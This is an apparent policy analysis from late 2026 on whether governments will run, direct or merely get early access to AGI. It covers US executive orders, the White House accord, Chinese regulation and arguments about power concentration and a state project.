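The dangers that delayed the 2026 models were narrow enough for companies to deal with them separately. Anthropic could restrict hacking with a classifier because relatively few customers need it. The danger of an AGI may come from its general ability to plan and act over long periods. Customers would be paying for that same ability, so no classifier could remove it without removing most of the product. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest precedent. Its fault affected everything it did, so OpenAI had no safe part to sell, and customers had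 to wait for a different model.

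## Government control and research-only access

By early December 2026, no government was known to be building AGI itself, and none had taken over a company that was. The US government had asked for early access to some models and accepted the leading companies' promise to police themselves. So far, companies appear to control development, with some government access. The idea of a secret government AGI laboratory comes from a small group of texts, most of which recommend or oppose a government project without predicting one.

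### Five possible arrangements

A government could shape early AGI in at least five ways:

| Arrangement | Who decides how AGI is used | Who could use it first | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | The government | Officials and government researchers | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |
| Company project under state direction | The government, through contracts or orders | Company staff and agencies | Makers of fighter jets |
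| Priority access for agencies | The company | Company staff, then agencies | The US order of June 2026 |
| International research centre | Member states | The centre's scientists | CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva |
| Legal limit on who may run AGI | Lawmakers or a regulator | Licence holders | Nuclear power stations |

Only a state-run project or an international centre would confine AGI to officials and researchers by design. A company under state direction could still sell a weaker version to the public. State direction can also be limited. For example, *Why we need a TVA for AI*, by Kim, mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk.

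### An American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that the US would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that superintelligence would decide wars, that officials would eventually notice this, and that no startup could handle it safely. He also feared spies, and expected key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months without much better security, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

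Aschenbrenner wanted the government project he predicted, which is a reason to read his forecast with some care. He compared the project to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagined AI companies joining it more or less voluntarily. Dubach therefore goes too far in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* by describing it as the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. The forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still prove correct.

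In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something similar. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission set a very high bar for AGI, which would have to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, companies would still have built the AGI. The commission wanted to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long government contracts, and top priority for their supplies under Pentagon purchasing rules. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, called the plan a public-private partnership. The commission left open who could use the AGI.

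Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage. A giant data centre is visible to satellites, and a rival that expects to lose everything has little reason to wait. It could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the site. They call this stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and present it partly as a description of how states would behave and partly as advice. They say the United States should be ready to deter rivals in the same way, keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and make more chips at home.

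This kind of deterrence works only if each side can see how far along the other is. Even METR's team inside Anthropic couldn't say precisely how fast the company was moving. A foreign intelligence service would have much worse access, so it might attack too late or over a false alarm.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers whether Western countries should merge their AGI work, without predicting whether they will. A merger would end the race between American companies, but it might push China to race harder. A single project could have better security, but it would also be a more attractive target for spies. A merger would more clearly concentrate power, because there would be no rival Western project to check the people in charge. For that reason, Hadshar and Davidson lean against it.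 They would rather spend effort on making either arrangement safer than on bringing about a single project.

### A "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" is used for very different plans. Gary Marcus called for an international AI laboratory on CERN's model in 2017. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the comparison for a plan to fund huge data centres for European scientists and companies. Neither plan would have kept AI inside the laboratory. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and forbids military work, so an AGI laboratory that followed the same rules would publish its methods for building AGI.

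The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, is much closer to research-only access. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. This is also a recommendation, and it would be hard to carry out because a single country with enough chips could ignore the ban.

Researchers who plan for several futures don't assume that AI development will be centralised. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has drawn up its own blueprint for a CERN for AI, but its *Advanced AI possible futures* includes some scenarios with one dominant developer and others with several competing ones.

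### Plan A and legal limits

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments do step in. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act. They delay it to 2040 with a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

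The public would still have very capable AI during the delay. The economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. Plan A therefore limits AI's capabilities much more than it limits who may use AI.

A reader who commented on the announcement asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies in the story. The reader argued that politicians who believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would be unlikely to leave it to private companies, and that voters who dislike AI companies might favor the candidate with the simplest answer. This is a real gap in the story, because a government strong enough to impose Plan A on the companies would also be strong enough to seize them, and its leaders might prefer to do that.

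Other proposals would stop development sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends a treaty that would ban the largest training runs and monitor large collections of chips. In November 2026, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was responding to a warning that "superintelligence is arriving" from Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now runs AI at Meta.

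### What Washington has done

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a state AI project. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and use it to train AI. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to speed up scientific discovery in fields such as fusion and new materials, not to build AGI. Within a month the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, so even this project relies on private companies.

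Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 deals more directly with who gets a powerful model first. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorise a licensing system.

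Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* describes the 30-day government period as coming before public release. The order puts it before release to trusted partners, which would put agencies further ahead. A full 30 days, added to the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, would have given agencies a 93-day lead over the public. With GPT-6 Astra, the lead would have been 31 days. In both cases, the company's own staff would still have had access first.

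An early draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory, and a later one would have given the government 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, partly because he worried that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China.

The final version covers only models with advanced hacking skills, so it might not cover an AI that could replace a company's researchers but was no better at hacking than older models. It also doesn't limit how a company uses a model internally.

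The power to help choose partners could become more important than the 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that officials could use this against companies in conflict with the administration. The worry is reasonable because, shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of the company's models, and Anthropic sued. The NSA still kept working with Anthropic throughout, which it would have had less reason to do if the government could build an equally good model itself.

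On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

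Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force is a committee, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not operate as a research laboratory. Its charter requires it to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days and to look for ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI still sounds like the beginning of Aschenbrenner's project, and Clayton's explanation fits it too. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

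By 16 October the force had started work and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days, so its report should appear around February 2027. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. That would move Washington further from running AI development itself.

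The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. Its job is to coordinate investigations and prosecutions and to protect American AI from misuse, including by foreign states, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

On 3 December Clayton's force met the accord's signatories, and the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that January date. The deadlines make the accord firmer, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

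### China's arrangements

China's government has more formal power over what AI companies offer the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before launching generative AI services that could influence public opinion. But the rules exempt organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore use an AGI for its own research before it had permission to sell it.

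State bodies also hold small "golden shares" in subsidiaries of large technology companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which give officials a say in how those businesses run. None of this is a national AGI project like the one in *AI 2027*. Companies such as DeepSeek have published their models for anyone to download, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the technology under state control.

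Outsiders know less about Chinese laboratories than about American ones, so a secret project there is possible. The Chinese government could also start one faster than the US government could, because the Communist Party can give a private company orders without waiting for a new law.

### Objections to a state project

Unlike the atomic bomb, which had no customers, AGI is being built by companies that already have many. These companies also own the chips and data centres and employ the staff. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $30 billion in recent prices. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about three times that adjusted figure each year. A government that took their best models off the market would have to replace much of that money or accept slower progress.

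Supporters can reply that the state doesn't need to own anything. It can sign contracts, as the commission suggested, and the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first. That would probably work for chips. It would work less well for researchers, who can resign, although some might gladly join a public project if they thought the private race was reckless. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for a takeover for a similar reason, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't be left to oligarchs.

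Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. Soviet spies stole the design of an American atomic bomb despite the Manhattan Project's military security, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. AI companies are much easier targets. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing American model weights and so has fuller access to them than the US government does. Aschenbrenner would reply that this is why the state should take over security. He has a point, since no startup can defend itself well against a foreign intelligence service. But a government could require and pay for better security without running the research.

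Clayton's remark about being first is the usual answer to the fear of provoking rivals: if China is racing anyway, holding back would only give it the lead. This argument defends the present private race better than it would a state project, because rivals would see a military purpose in a government programme to win superintelligence but can't be sure of one in a company selling chatbots. That difference may not last. Once a company's AI is good enough to decide a war, a rival government has as much reason to attack the company's data centres as it would if the state owned them.

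The most serious objection is that one project would concentrate power. A president who controlled the only AGI would be well placed to carry out the kind of coup that Forethought describes. Aschenbrenner trusted American checks and balances, which he said had held for over 200 years, but during that time presidents still needed other people to carry out their orders.

Defenders of a state project can fairly answer that private control also concentrates power, in unelected executives. That is a good reason for courts and Congress to supervise several projects, but not to merge them into one. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects to government control altogether, arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for it on the same grounds. The pattern is real, but it can't show that AGI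 is as safe to leave alone as earlier technologies were.

### Who controls the leading models

American practice in early December 2026 was closest to priority access for agencies:

| Decision or asset | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the models and most of the chips | Companies |
| Use of a new model for AI research | Companies, with no legal limit on timing |
| Date of release | Companies, with an optional government preview of some models |
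| Choice of early partners | Companies, with help from officials if they take part in the voluntary scheme |
| Safety checks under the accord | Companies and the auditors they hire |

The companies were asking for more state control than the government wanted. On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed giving the US government the power to block training runs and releases, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and small ones can't. Axios found no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

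One of Amodei's proposals would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. At present, a company could use an AGI for AI research the day training ends. Under his rule, agencies and perhaps even paying customers could use the system before the company could use it for that research, which would reverse the usual expectation about early AGI.

Companies were also holding models back without being ordered to. Axios reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had recently postponed releases. If an AGI stayed inside a company in 2027, the company's own decision to delay release would be a more likely reason than a government seizure.

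Congress could still change the balance, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Even if every Democrat voted for an AI law that Trump opposed, an override would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures that both parties like are more likely to pass, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft before they train anything more powerful.
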